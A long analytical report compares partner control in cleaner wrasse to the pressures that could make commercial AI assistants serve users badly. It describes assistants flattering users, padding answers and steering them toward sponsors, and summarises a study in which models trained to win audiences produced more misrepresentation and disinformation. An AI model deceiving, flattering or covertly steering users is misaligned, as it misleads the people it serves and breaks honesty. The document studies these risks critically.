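# What keeps cleaner fish honest, and whether the same mechanisms can keep AI assistants honest

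## The cleaner, its clients and the AI assistant

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse (*Labroides dimidiatus*) is a striped fish about as long as a finger. It lives on coral reefs from the Red Sea to the Great Barrier Reef and gets nearly all of its food from the bodies of other fish, known as its clients. It eats the parasites on a client's skin and gills, and sometimes swims into the client's mouth to reach more. But it prefers the mucus that protects the client's skin, and often eats it. Biologists call this cheating because the cleaner benefits at its partner's expense during a service, but they don't mean to imply anything about its intentions.

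For more than twenty years, biologists have studied why cleaners eat far less mucus than they could. They attribute this restraint to partner control, which is any response by a partner that makes cheating less rewarding. A client exercises partner control when it responds to a bite by swimming off or chasing the cleaner.

AI assistants, the chatbots and software agents that answer questions and carry out tasks for people, raise a similar problem. An assistant can give users what they need, but it can also flatter them or prolong the conversation, which may earn more for the company behind it. No law or contract binds the fish, so whatever keeps them fairly honest must work by penalizing cheating. This report asks which of those penalties have an effective equivalent for assistants.

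### At the cleaning station

A cleaner stays at its cleaning station, a patch of reef a few cubic metres in size, and most clients come to it there. Bshary and Noë (2003), in *Biological Markets*, describe how a client invites inspection by spreading its pectoral fins and hanging still in the water, head up or head down depending on the species. Kang, Ramirez-Calero and colleagues (2023), in *Gene losses, parallel evolution and heightened expression confer adaptations*, report that 208 fish species clean others at least now and then, but only 16, including the bluestreak, live almost entirely by cleaning.

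Grutter (1996), in *Parasite removal rates by the cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus*, combined counts of inspections at Lizard Island, on the Great Barrier Reef, with an analysis of cleaners' stomach contents. The average cleaner made 2,297 inspections a day in 256 minutes, or less than seven seconds per inspection. It ate about 1,218 parasites a day, roughly one for every two inspections, and these were mostly the larvae of small crustaceans called gnathiid isopods. Many of the inspections were repeat visits, since a typical client seeks cleaning 5 to 30 times a day. Clients have reason to return often because the parasites come back quickly. When Grutter halved the gnathiids on some fish, their loads returned to normal within one to six days.

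Researchers disputed for decades whether clients benefit from being cleaned. *Do cleaning organisms reduce the stress response of client reef fish?* describes an early experiment in which a researcher removed every known cleaner from some reefs. Within days, many fish had left and many of the rest had fungal infections, but the study had no control reefs and several attempts to repeat it failed. The paper also describes a rival theory that grew out of those failures, which holds that clients come because they like the touch of the cleaner's fins and get no health benefit.

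The best evidence against that theory comes from an eight-and-a-half-year experiment at Lizard Island. Waldie, Blomberg and colleagues (2011), in *Long-Term Effects of the Cleaner Fish Labroides dimidiatus*, compared 16 small patch reefs, seven of which researchers had kept free of cleaners for the whole period. On those seven, fish that stay on one reef were 37% less abundant, with 23% fewer species. Among fish that move between reefs, adults were 23% less abundant and juveniles 65% less. Some of these fish may have moved to other reefs, but that can't explain why two species of damselfish that rarely leave their reef were smaller where there were no cleaners. (For one of the two, the difference was statistically significant only after Waldie and colleagues left out two reefs with seven fish each.) Part of the effect may be indirect, for example because predators are less aggressive near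 cleaners. Still, clients benefited overall from having cleaners on the reef, even though the cleaners took their usual share of mucus.

### Predators, visitors and residents

Clients differ in how they can respond to a cleaner that bites them. Bshary and Noë estimate that about 15% of client species are predators that hunt fish of the cleaner's size. The other 85% graze or eat plankton, and their options depend on how far they range. A visitor client, which some biologists call a choosy client, ranges over several cleaning stations, so it can go elsewhere for its next visit. The long-nosed parrotfish is an example. A resident client, such as a small damselfish, has only one station in its territory and must use the cleaner there. Predators may also range widely or stay put, but this seems to make little difference because cleaners hardly ever bite either sort.

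The obvious model for these dealings is the prisoner's dilemma, which dominated the theory of cooperation for years. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each player then does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. When the same two players meet many times, cooperation can be sustained by a strategy called tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the partner's previous move.

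A parrotfish cannot play tit-for-tat, because it is a grazer and a cleaner's body has nothing it could take in return for lost mucus. It therefore has no T, the game's payoff for exploiting a cooperative partner. It can stay, swim off or attack, but it loses the rest of its cleaning if it swims off, and attacking takes time and effort. Only predators can exploit a cleaner in return, by eating it. Bshary and Noë point out that the stakes are unequal even then, since a cheated predator loses a little mucus while a cleaner that is eaten loses its life.

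A client that cannot retaliate can still leave. Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, model a single visit in which leaving is the client's only defence. At time *t* the client gains *k* − *t* from a further moment of cleaning, where *k* is its need for cleaning on arrival and the gain shrinks as the parasites run out. If the cleaner exploits the client at a rate *x*(*t*), the client's net gain is *k* − *t* − *x*(*t*), and it leaves when this falls to zero. The cleaner does not know *k*. Unless needs vary very unevenly among clients, the cleaner does best to exploit most at the start and progressively less afterwards, because the clients still present gain less and less from further cleaning and so tolerate less exploitation.

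Unlike tit-for-tat models, this model does not require the two fish to meet again. The client is only partly protected, because the cleaner always takes something from it. Clients that need little cleaning do best to stay away.

### Jolts and plates

Nearly all the evidence about what restrains cleaners rests on two measurements, one of which is the jolt, a sudden shudder of the client's whole body when the cleaner's mouth touches it. Observers count jolts from a few metres away or on video. One researcher scored all the recordings for *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* without knowing which site or treatment each came from.

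A client's jolt is treated as a sign that the cleaner cheated. Bshary and Noë cite experiments in which clients with fewer parasites jolted more, though they would be expected to jolt less if removing parasites caused the jolts. In another test, cleaners in a tank could choose between prawns and an anaesthetised surgeonfish that had no parasites and could not react. Most scraped at the surgeonfish. So cleaners do eat client tissue when nothing stops them, and a client that is awake reacts when they do.

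Jolts are an imperfect measure of cheating. Removing a parasite may sometimes cause a jolt too, and a bite that the client does not feel goes uncounted. There is also some doubt about whether the method works for other cleaners. *Lack of strategic service provisioning by Pederson's cleaner shrimp* discusses an experiment with another cleaner shrimp in which only 10 of 54 client fish jolted repeatedly, and the identity of the client explained twenty times as much of the variation in jolting as the identity of the shrimp. Perhaps some fish simply jolt more easily than others. The evidence for wrasses is better.

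Jolt counts on a reef are also hard to interpret more generally, because they are observational and clients differ in many ways at once. Visitors jolt less than residents on average, which may be because cleaners treat clients better when they can leave. But when Bshary and Noë compared only species of similar size, they found no significant difference between visitors and residents.

Plate experiments get round this by replacing the client with a plate of food. For *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter (2005) caught 24 cleaners and taught them to feed from Plexiglas plates. Each plate held seven bits of prawn and seven bits of a less attractive mixture of prawn and fish flakes, arranged in random order. The prawn stands in for mucus and the mixture for parasites. When their choice had no consequences, every fish preferred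 prawn, which made up 91% of the first seven items eaten.

The 24 fish were then split into three groups of eight. In the first group, the plate stayed still whatever the fish ate. In the second, the experimenter used a lever to pull the plate away as soon as the fish ate prawn. The plate came back after a minute the first time, but stayed out for two hours after a second prawn. In the third, the experimenter used the lever to chase the fish around the tank for a second or two each time it ate prawn, and took the plate away after the second chase. Eating flakes never had any consequence. After six such sessions, every fish got a plate that stayed still whatever it ate. The first group now preferred prawn even more strongly than before, while the other two groups ate significantly less of it than at the start.

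Because the experimenter sets the rule, a result like this shows that the client's response causes the change in the cleaner, which jolt counts alone cannot show. It does not separate the responses perfectly, because the fish in the chasing group also lost the plate after a second prawn, and some of what they learned may have come from the loss. The plate also punishes more reliably than a real client does. The experimenter sees every piece of prawn disappear and always reacts, whereas a real client may miss a bite and, unlike the plate, has to use energy to chase the cleaner.

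*The interplay between satiation and temptation* reports that well-fed cleaners treated real clients better, both on the reef and in tanks, but that tests with plates in place of clients showed this effect only when the preferred food was not too tempting.

Reef observations and tank experiments have mostly produced similar results when researchers have used both on the same question. Pessina and colleagues tested their prediction that cleaners cheat less as a visit goes on. In video from the reefs of Moorea, in French Polynesia, the wait between a client's first and second jolt was about 38% longer than the wait before the first. In tanks, cleaners ate more flakes before their second piece of prawn than before their first. They did so from the start of the experiment, which suggests that they brought the habit from the reef.

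### The assistant and commercial selection

An assistant here is a deployed AI model that answers or acts for a user, and its developer is the company that trains it and earns money from it. Developers do not write an assistant's manner into it line by line. Much of it emerges from what can be called commercial selection, in which developers keep, copy and build on the model versions that bring in more revenue, use or approval.

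To build an AI assistant, a developer first trains a model to predict text, then shows people pairs of answers to the same request and asks which they prefer. The developer uses these choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is usually modeled as 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), so a bigger gap in scores means a more confident prediction of the rater's choice. The developer then adjusts the assistant until its answers score well. Because the score estimates approval, it matches what is true or useful to the extent that raters can tell, and a rater who cannot check a medical answer may well prefer the one that sounds more certain. Developers also train assistants on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that runs, where pleasing a rater does not raise the score.

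The developer then tests a candidate version on a random share of its live users, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares, for example, how often people in each group press the approval button, return the next day, or keep paying. Staff weigh these numbers against running costs and the results of capability and safety tests, then decide whether to release the version. Outsiders rarely learn how much each consideration counted.

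Any revenue that a released version of the assistant earns pays for the computing and the people that produce its successor. The successor usually inherits training data and methods, and often the ratings that users gave the previous version. Developers withdraw versions that do badly.

This chain can produce an assistant that exploits people even if nobody in it wants one. If flattery raises ratings and return visits, a more flattering version has an advantage at several successive points. More hopefully, so does a version that solves people's problems better. Which version spreads depends on whether the measurements can distinguish flattery from help.

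### Who is the cleaner?

Users fit the client's role fairly well. Someone who can open a rival assistant in another window resembles a visitor client, and someone whose employer has bought a single assistant for the whole office is closer to a resident. The opportunity to cheat is about as one-sided as it is with the parrotfish. Some users do abuse assistants, but a person who receives a flattering and useless answer gains nothing by giving a bad prompt in return. Predatory clients are harder to match to users, because hardly any single user could threaten a developer as a grouper can threaten a wrasse, and the bodies that might, such as courts and regulators, are not clients.

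The cleaner's role is harder to assign. On the reef, the same fish bites the client, eats the food, is chased and remembers the chase. With an assistant, these are split between the model and its developer. The model produces the flattering answer, but the developer receives the money, loses out when a customer leaves, and can change the model afterwards. The two together make the better counterpart, because the developer profits while the user deals with the model, whose behaviour can surprise even the developer. The drawback is that a loss to the developer does no good until the developer changes the model in response, a step the fish does not need.

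The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argued in a 2025 paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* that smartphones have changed from partners into parasites. They also made the case in an essay for general readers, which ScienceAlert republished. On their account, phones at first benefited both sides, but turned parasitic as they became hard to do without and popular apps came to serve the interests of companies and advertisers more faithfully than those of users. Brown and Brooks treat the phone as the parasite, but they also write, as quoted by Downes (2025), that a phone's activity partly reflects the goals of the companies that made it and its apps.

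Brown and Brooks also use the cleaner wrasse to show how policing keeps a partnership in balance. They argue that policing requires the ability to detect exploitation and respond to it, and that phone users are weak in both. They therefore put their hopes in collective measures such as Australia's ban on social media for children. Their distinction between detection and response is useful and applies directly to AI assistants. However, their account of the reef is brief and doesn't separate chasing a cheat from withholding further visits. Mostly, different clients use these two responses, and the ones that chase are those with no other cleaner to visit. Brown and Brooks attribute part of users' weakness to their reliance on phones for everyday tasks and services, which makes phones hard to give up. But resident clients can't switch cleaners either, and they can still respond to cheating by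 chasing the cleaner.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) applies the biology of mutualism to AI in general. Mohseni's sanctions that could keep AI systems in line include developers retiring a misaligned model and customers no longer using it.

### Learning and selection

Two processes shape how a cleaner treats its clients, at very different speeds. One is learning within a single life. A cleaner gets feedback on its behaviour from more than 2,000 interactions a day, and Bshary and Grutter suggest that this is why their fish mastered the plates in six sessions. Young cleaners also learn by watching. In *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating*, Truskanov, Emery and Bshary (2020) let ten juveniles see an adult lose its plate whenever it ate prawn. Those juveniles later ate more flakes than ten others that had seen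 plates come and go without an adult feeding from them.

Local differences between cleaners probably come from learning as well, because cleaner larvae drift in open water and have little control over where they settle, which should mix the genes of cleaners on neighbouring reefs (Triki, Emery and colleagues, 2020, *Brain morphology predicts social intelligence in wild cleaner fish*).

The other process is natural selection across generations, which produced the fish that learns. Kang and colleagues compared the bluestreak's genome with those of seven other wrasses and found 41 genes with signs of positive selection, some of them involved in signalling between nerve cells. Nobody has found a gene that makes cleaners serve their clients honestly, and because the bluestreak was the only full-time cleaner in the comparison, it is hard to be sure that cleaning drove any particular change.

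Training an AI assistant on human ratings resembles how a cleaner learns. The assistant produces an answer, gets a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well, over a very large number of trials. But the scores come from raters and a reward model, mostly before the assistant serves its users. A cleaner trained this way would learn by feeding from plates in a laboratory, then go out to the reef with its habits fixed.

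Competition between versions and between companies resembles selection, since some variants persist and leave descendants while others vanish. But people choose the variants on purpose, which Mohseni notes is closer to domestication than to natural selection. An assistant's learned habits also pass directly to the next generation. What a cleaner learns dies with it, except for what juveniles picked up by watching, whereas a developer can run copies of a trained model in millions of conversations at once and build its successor from the same data.

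A cleaner that a client has just chased usually behaves itself when the two meet again a few minutes later. Some AI assistants keep notes on a user between conversations, so a complaint may improve their later answers to that user. Without such notes, a user who closes the window in annoyance does not change the model, and the departure becomes at most one entry in the figures that the developer consults before the next release.

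## When cheating pays

Partner control matters only if cleaners would otherwise gain by cheating. Their stomachs usually contain some client tissue along with the parasites, but that alone doesn't show that they want it. Cleaners might prefer mucus to parasites, or they might eat mucus only where parasites are too scarce to be worth searching for. If scarcity were the reason, a client covered in parasites would be unlikely to be cheated.

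In *Cleaner wrasse prefer client mucus* (*Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, 2003), Grutter and Bshary trained cleaners to feed from plates and offered them four foods: parrotfish mucus, gnathiids, parasitic flatworms called monogeneans, and boiled flour glue as a control. The cleaners ate more mucus and more flatworms than gnathiids, and they took gnathiids only slightly more often than glue.

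Cleaners therefore don't dislike parasites in general, and a client whose parasites were mostly flatworms might have little conflict with its cleaner. But cleaners eat mostly gnathiids, which they barely prefer to flour paste, and they have to pick these off clients covered in mucus, which they like better.

How much a cleaner gains by eating a client's mucus depends on the client's species. When researchers offered cleaners equal amounts of parrotfish and snapper mucus, they readily came to prefer the parrotfish mucus. The preference disappeared when the researchers cut the amount of parrotfish mucus by three quarters.

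Cleaners may prefer mucus for its nutritional value. *Fish mucus versus parasitic gnathiid isopods as sources of energy and sunscreens* (Eckes et al., 2015) reports that the mucus of most client species tested had more calories and protein per gram of dry weight than gnathiids did. The mucus was also rich in compounds that absorb ultraviolet light. Gnathiids lacked these compounds, which fish can get only from food, so a cleaner that eats mucus may gain some protection from the sun at the client's expense. Fresh mucus is mostly water, though, so dry weight is an imperfect guide to the value of a mouthful.

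### Full cleaners and hungry cleaners

If mucus is this attractive, a cleaner's hunger should affect how often it cheats its clients, but the direction isn't obvious. A full cleaner might cheat more, because it can do without the next client and so may care less about driving that client away. Or it might cheat less, because another bite of mucus is worth less to it, while the client reacts just as strongly.

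*The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* (Triki, Li Richter and colleagues, 2025) combines old field notes, seven tank experiments and a mathematical model. The field notes came from Ras Mohammed in Egypt, where observers had followed 16 cleaners for three to four hours each in 1998 and 1999. Triki and colleagues treated a cleaner as full if it had just served at least three visitor clients in a row for a total of a minute or more. Visitors tend to be large, and large fish carry more parasites. The team then checked how the cleaner treated its next client when that client was a resident that did not hunt other fish.

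Across 17 resident species, clients jolted less per second of cleaning after such a run of visitors than at other times. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times if the run of visitors had no effect. But nobody measured how much the cleaners had eaten, and a busy spell may change other things too, such as whether more visitors are waiting nearby.

In tank experiments in 2010, 2017 and 2018, clients jolted less with full cleaners than with hungry ones, although the 2018 result only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.049). Full cleaners could feed from a plate five minutes before meeting a client, while hungry ones had last eaten the previous afternoon. Every cleaner went through both conditions, and the people who scored the videos did not know whether a cleaner was full or hungry. In 2010, 16 cleaners each met a damselfish, a monocle bream and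 a striated surgeonfish in ten-minute sessions. In 2017 and again in 2018, 20 cleaners each met one surgeonfish in 15-minute sessions.

The damselfish, the only one of the three species in the 2010 experiment that represented small residents, showed no effect of the cleaner's appetite. This is poor evidence that appetite matters only to clients that can go elsewhere. The field data came entirely from residents and showed a clear effect, and the three species in the 2010 experiment did not differ significantly in how much the cleaner's appetite mattered. The damselfish also jolted less than the others to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

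A more serious problem is that the researchers counted jolts per second, which can't rule out that a full cleaner pecks more slowly at everything, parasites included. Clients would then jolt less often without getting a better mix of bites.

If full cleaners do serve clients better, the timing may explain how they benefit. Triki and colleagues point out that good service affects how the same client behaves at its next visit, 10 to 40 minutes later. By then the cleaner is probably as hungry as usual again. It gives up little by holding back while it is full, and it can benefit when it needs food again.

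### When the plates disagreed

With plates, the experimenter can count what the cleaner eats, so slow pecking is not a problem. In four further experiments, Triki and colleagues offered cleaners plates with three pieces of prawn and three of the flake mixture, and removed the plate as soon as the fish ate prawn. They tested each fish in some trials when it was hungry and in others after extra food, and measured restraint by how many flake items it ate for each piece of prawn.

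Experiments have given conflicting results on whether cleaners show more restraint when full. The 16 cleaners tested in 2004 did, while the 18 tested in 2017 showed less. Another 18, tested in the first of two experiments in 2018, showed no significant difference.

The flake mixture was probably responsible. The researchers had measured it roughly by volume, about one part flakes to two parts prawn, and the research station had stocked different brands of flakes over the years without recording which. A less appetizing mixture makes pure prawn more tempting. So for the last experiment, in 2018, they weighed the ingredients and gave 20 cleaners two versions, one with 10% flakes and the other with 40%.

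With 40% flakes, the fish ate fewer flake items per piece of prawn overall, and full fish showed significantly less restraint than hungry ones. This makes sense if a hungry fish will eat food it likes less to keep the plate, while a full one has less to lose by eating the prawn.

With 10% flakes, full and hungry fish behaved much the same (P = 0.55). Triki and colleagues conclude that full cleaners show more restraint when temptation is low, but this experiment doesn't support that half of their claim. The only plate experiment that gives it significant support is the one from 2004, which used a mixture nobody had weighed. The plate experiments are good evidence that full cleaners cheat more when temptation is strong, but the evidence that they cheat less when it is weak comes mainly from live clients and is subject to the doubt about slow pecking.

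### One equation, two outcomes

The model shows how one mechanism could produce both results. It assumes that a cleaner cheats more as long as the benefit of cheating exceeds its cost, and settles at the rate where the two are equal. That rate is

r* = (1 − exp(−10e^(−γx))) / (1 − exp(−10e^(−10x)))

where x is the amount of food the cleaner has already eaten. The top line is the benefit of cheating. The bottom line is the cost per unit of cheating, which comes from losing the plate. Both shrink as the fish fills up, because food matters less to a full fish whether it is gaining or losing it. The parameter γ sets how fast the benefit shrinks. Triki and colleagues interpret it as food quality: the better the alternative to prawn, the higher γ is and the sooner cheating loses its appeal.

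Before the fish has eaten anything, x is 0, the top and bottom lines are equal, and r* is 1 whatever γ is. By x = 0.3, the bottom line has fallen to about 0.39. If γ is 5, the top line is still about 0.89, so r* is about 2.3 and the fish cheats more than twice as much as when it was hungry. If γ is 20, the top line has fallen to about 0.024, so r* is about 0.06 and cheating has almost stopped. If γ is 10, r* stays at 1. A fish that has eaten therefore cheats more than a hungry one if the benefit of cheating falls more slowly than the cost, and less if it falls faster.

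Since r* can rise above 1, it can't be the share of bites that are cheating, and is best read as a multiple of a hungry cleaner's cheating rate. Even then, its value is absurd for a very full fish, exceeding 140 when γ = 5 and x = 1. The researchers chose the values of γ to illustrate the possibilities and did not estimate them from the fish. The model shows whether cheating should rise or fall as a cleaner fills up, and why the direction can change, but it is not independent evidence that cleaners behave this way.

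Triki and colleagues propose a follow-up experiment with live clients. Parasites probably taste much the same across client species, while mucus quality varies. Full cleaners should therefore cheat more on clients with rich mucus and few parasites than on clients with poor mucus and many parasites.

Appetite may also explain an odd result from an earlier study. Researchers removed half the cleaners, so the rest were in greater demand. In most markets, that would let the remaining sellers offer a worse deal, but clients did not jolt more often. One possible explanation is that clients that had gone without cleaning carried more parasites, which made them more tolerant of cheating but also filled the cleaners up faster, and the two effects cancelled out.

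### What counts as cheating

All of these experiments count a bite of mucus as cheating. In *Cheaters must prosper*, Jones and colleagues (2015) object to labels of this kind. Biologists worry that cheats in a mutualism might spread and destroy the benefits of cooperation. That can happen only if cheating gives an individual more surviving offspring than its honest rivals, while leaving its partner with fewer. When Jones and colleagues reviewed several of the best-studied mutualisms, they found many reports of poor partners but very little evidence from reproduction that any were cheats in this sense.

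By that standard, the evidence that cleaners cheat is incomplete. The nutritional measurements by Eckes and colleagues make it plausible that mucus benefits the cleaner and that losing it harms the client, but they cover calories and sunscreen, not offspring. Researchers would have to show that cleaners that bite more leave more descendants, which would be very hard because the larvae drift away in open water. It is also unclear which fish to compare, since there is no separate strain of honest cleaners. Every cleaner seems to take some mucus, and how much depends on the client and on how hungry the cleaner is.

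A narrower definition of cheating is enough for studying what restrains a cleaner. Pessina and colleagues call each bite of mucus a defection and each parasite eaten a cooperative act, without counting offspring. Such a study only needs to show that the cleaner prefers mucus, that clients react against losing it, and that the cleaner adjusts to their reaction. Feeding experiments with plates and observations of client jolts can establish all three.

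This seems right, but the objection limits what we can conclude from counting client jolts. Clients at Lizard Island lost mucus to cleaners but still did better with them than without them, so frequent cheating is not evidence that the partnership is about to collapse.

The distinction between a poor partner and a cheat is also useful for AI. An assistant that recommends a bad laptop because it knows little about laptops is a poor partner. It is a cheat in the stricter sense only if commercial selection favors versions that give such advice, while their users do worse.

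### The assistant's mucus

For an AI assistant, the equivalent of the mucus that cleaner fish cheat to eat is whatever its developer gains when the assistant serves the user worse. The developer gains attention when a conversation runs longer than the user needs, which improves usage figures and leaves room for more advertising if the assistant carries it. The developer can also gain users' approval when the assistant flatters them.

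The other two gains are more direct. Businesses that build on a model commonly pay by the amount of text it reads and writes, so the developer earns more from a padded answer than from a short one, and more from an agent that takes 20 steps where five would do. Under a flat monthly fee, each extra answer costs the developer computing power without bringing in more money, so the developer can save money by cutting answers short or passing hard questions to a cheaper model. A long answer can therefore be a sign of cheating or of good service, depending on how the user pays.

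Advertising puts the developer in the position closest to the cleaner's, because it adds a second source of income that competes with good service in the same conversation. An advertisement beside the answer takes some of the user's attention but doesn't change the answer. Sponsored steering is worse because a seller's payment changes the answer itself, for example by moving a product up the list, leaving out a cheaper rival or describing the sponsor's product more warmly. The user may have no way to tell which recommendations were paid for.

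Suppose a sponsor pays the developer *s* for a recommendation that serves the user worse than an honest one would. With probability *p*, the user notices and leaves, and the developer loses future income *L*. Steering the user is profitable if *s* > *pL*. As a hypothetical example, suppose the sponsor pays $2. If the user is a subscriber who would bring in another $100, steering is profitable only if fewer than one in 50 such users would notice and leave. For a user on a free plan who would bring in another $5, the threshold rises to two in five.

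Free users are therefore the most exposed to cheating. They resemble clients with plenty of mucus and few parasites, because serving them honestly earns the developer little. By the same arithmetic, an assistant could steer people for a long time without losing many of them, if the steering is subtle enough to keep *p* small.

### Training models to win an audience

Developers don't have to intend any of this. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win customers, voters or readers would make it more deceptive as a side effect. They used two small models with publicly downloadable weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, or social media posts from news articles.

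For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages for a simulated audience. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 different people, each of whom gave reasons and picked a favourite. El and Zou then trained the writing model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, it learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

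They compared the trained models with the same models before training, on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for misrepresentation of the product in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the audience preferred the trained model 55.9% of the time.

| Task | Model | Gain in wins, in percentage points | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
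|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric in the election task and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media task also rose for both models. Some of the deception was small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the news article was at least 78.

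The study's best-known figures make the trade-off between sales and honesty look clearer than it was. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and its counts for the untrained model varied by more than this increase. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, which is much harder to dismiss.

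The results were weaker with a second simulated audience, whose members El and Zou described by age, sex, education and income instead of by a short biography. Training still increased support for the models. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in campaigns rose again on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou showed human participants pairs of sales texts from Llama and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly what the simulation had predicted. This shows that the trained pitches were more persuasive, but not that deception made them so. For Llama, deception can't have been the main reason if GPT-4o caught nearly all the misleading pitches. They would then make up only 2.6% of the total and could explain at most 2.6 points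 of a 5.9-point gain, even if each had turned a certain loss into a certain win.

It seems more likely that training taught the model a livelier and more specific style, and that invented details sometimes came with it. If so, a developer that removed the invented details might keep most of the extra sales, whereas a cleaner that gives up mucus loses the food it wanted. But the developer would have to look for invented details, and the sales figures alone would give it no reason to.

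The study also differs from sponsored steering because its models openly worked for the seller or candidate, while a sponsored assistant is supposed to work for the user. Still, both can come under the same pressure if a developer keeps whichever version sells more. The developer's rules can block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task, but they met no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

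### Would a richer developer cheat less?

If full cleaners treat clients better, perhaps a developer with plenty of money can afford to be more honest with its users. A company that may run out of cash next year gains little from a customer's loyalty three years from now, so it will tend to take the sponsor's $2 and risk losing the $100. A company with secure funding can wait for the $100. It can also afford to reject a version of its assistant that flatters users and raises revenue.

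But money helps in this way only when honest service will eventually bring a good return. A free user who will never pay much offers hardly any future income to protect, so patience changes little. Similarly, in the plate experiments, extra food did not make cleaners more restrained when the alternative to prawn was poor.

The larger problem is that a company can always use more revenue. Triki and colleagues make a similar point about ants that guard other species in return for food. A cleaner eats for itself, and each further mouthful is worth less to it. An ant can carry extra food home to help the colony grow, so extra food may not lose its value. A developer is more like the colony. It can spend extra revenue on computing power, staff and the next model, and its investors may want faster growth because they have already put in so much.

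It is also hard to tell which developers are the equivalent of well-fed cleaner fish. A company can have record revenue and still spend more than it earns, or have years of investors' money in the bank and no profitable product. We can therefore infer little from its accounts about how it treats users. A better test would be to ask one developer's free and paid assistants the same shopping questions, with and without a sponsor, and repeat them after the company had raised a large sum. If funding makes developers more honest, the assistants should favor the sponsor's product less after the fundraising, on both plans.

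## Noticing that one has been cheated

A client fish can respond to a bite only if it notices it. The cleaner takes mucus directly from the client's skin, so the client feels the bite as it happens. The client also knows which cleaner was responsible, unless two are serving it together.

A cheated client can respond at once. *Region specific changes in nonapeptide levels during client fish interactions* reports observations of ten tangs, a kind of surgeonfish, with bluestreak cleaners. The tangs that jolted most often also chased their cleaner most often (a correlation of 0.88). The sample is small, and tangs that received more cleaning both jolted and chased more, so the correlation doesn't prove that each jolt set off a chase. But it fits reports from the reef, where resident clients chase a cleaner after a bite that makes them jolt.

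### When the client cannot feel the bite

In an experiment Bshary and Grutter published in 2002, most cleaners scraped an anaesthetised surgeonfish instead of eating prawns. Cleaners like prawn very much in plate experiments, so a client that can't react must tempt them strongly.

An unconscious fish can't swim off or chase the cleaner, so the experiment removed response as well as detection, though it is often taken to show the effect of removing detection alone. The surgeonfish also had no parasites, so the result can't show how a cleaner would divide its bites on a normal client that felt nothing.

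Bshary and Grutter also tested awake clients, which carried an average of 42 parasites on one side of the body and none on the other. The clients jolted significantly more after 25 hours with a cleaner than in the first 15 minutes, and at similar rates whichever side the cleaner was feeding on. Soares, Bshary and colleagues (2008), in *The Meaning of Jolts by Fish Clients of Cleaning Gobies*, take this to mean that the cleaners had by then eaten the parasites on the infested side and switched to eating mucus.

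Pessina and colleagues point to two opposing effects that could reconcile this with the finding that cleaners cheat less as a visit goes on. The food on a client runs down during a visit, so the cleaner is increasingly tempted to bite, but the client's freedom to leave discourages biting. A client in a tank can't leave, so the second effect is missing.

Soares and colleagues ran a similar test in Barbados with another cleaner, the sharknose goby. Each of 12 gobies met one damselfish bathed in fresh water, which removes parasites, and one bathed in salt water, which is less effective. In the first interaction, the fish with fewer parasites jolted more. Over the first three interactions, the two groups did not differ significantly, perhaps because even the saltwater group had few parasites for the gobies to remove.

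Soares and colleagues also concede that nobody had directly shown that the bites that cause jolts are the ones that remove mucus or scales. The evidence is circumstantial but good, since cleaners' stomachs often contain both.

Even if jolts were a perfect sign that a cleaner had taken something from its client, they would reveal only that kind of bad service. A cleaner that searches carelessly and leaves half the parasites behind causes no jolt.

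### Services that the buyer cannot judge

A person who asks an assistant whether a mole looks dangerous, or whether a lease is fair, may never find out how good the answer was. Economists call such services credence goods, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. Car repair is the standard example. The driver can tell that the car now runs, but not whether it needed a new part or whether the mechanic fitted one.

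*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives a simple model of this difficulty. A customer has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment cures only the minor problem, and an expensive one cures both. The customer gains *v* from a cure and nothing otherwise. The customer is therefore satisfied with three of the four combinations of problem and treatment, and only a cheap treatment for a major problem leaves an obvious failure.

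The seller, who can see what is wrong, can cheat in three ways. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment for a major problem. Overtreatment means giving the expensive one for a minor problem. Overcharging means giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that competition, or even a single seller's self-interest, will keep treatment efficient under three conditions: customers are alike, they must accept treatment from whoever diagnoses them, and the market has verifiability, liability or both. Verifiability means customers can prove which treatment they received, so the seller can't bill for a different one. Liability means the seller must cure the problem, which rules out undertreatment.

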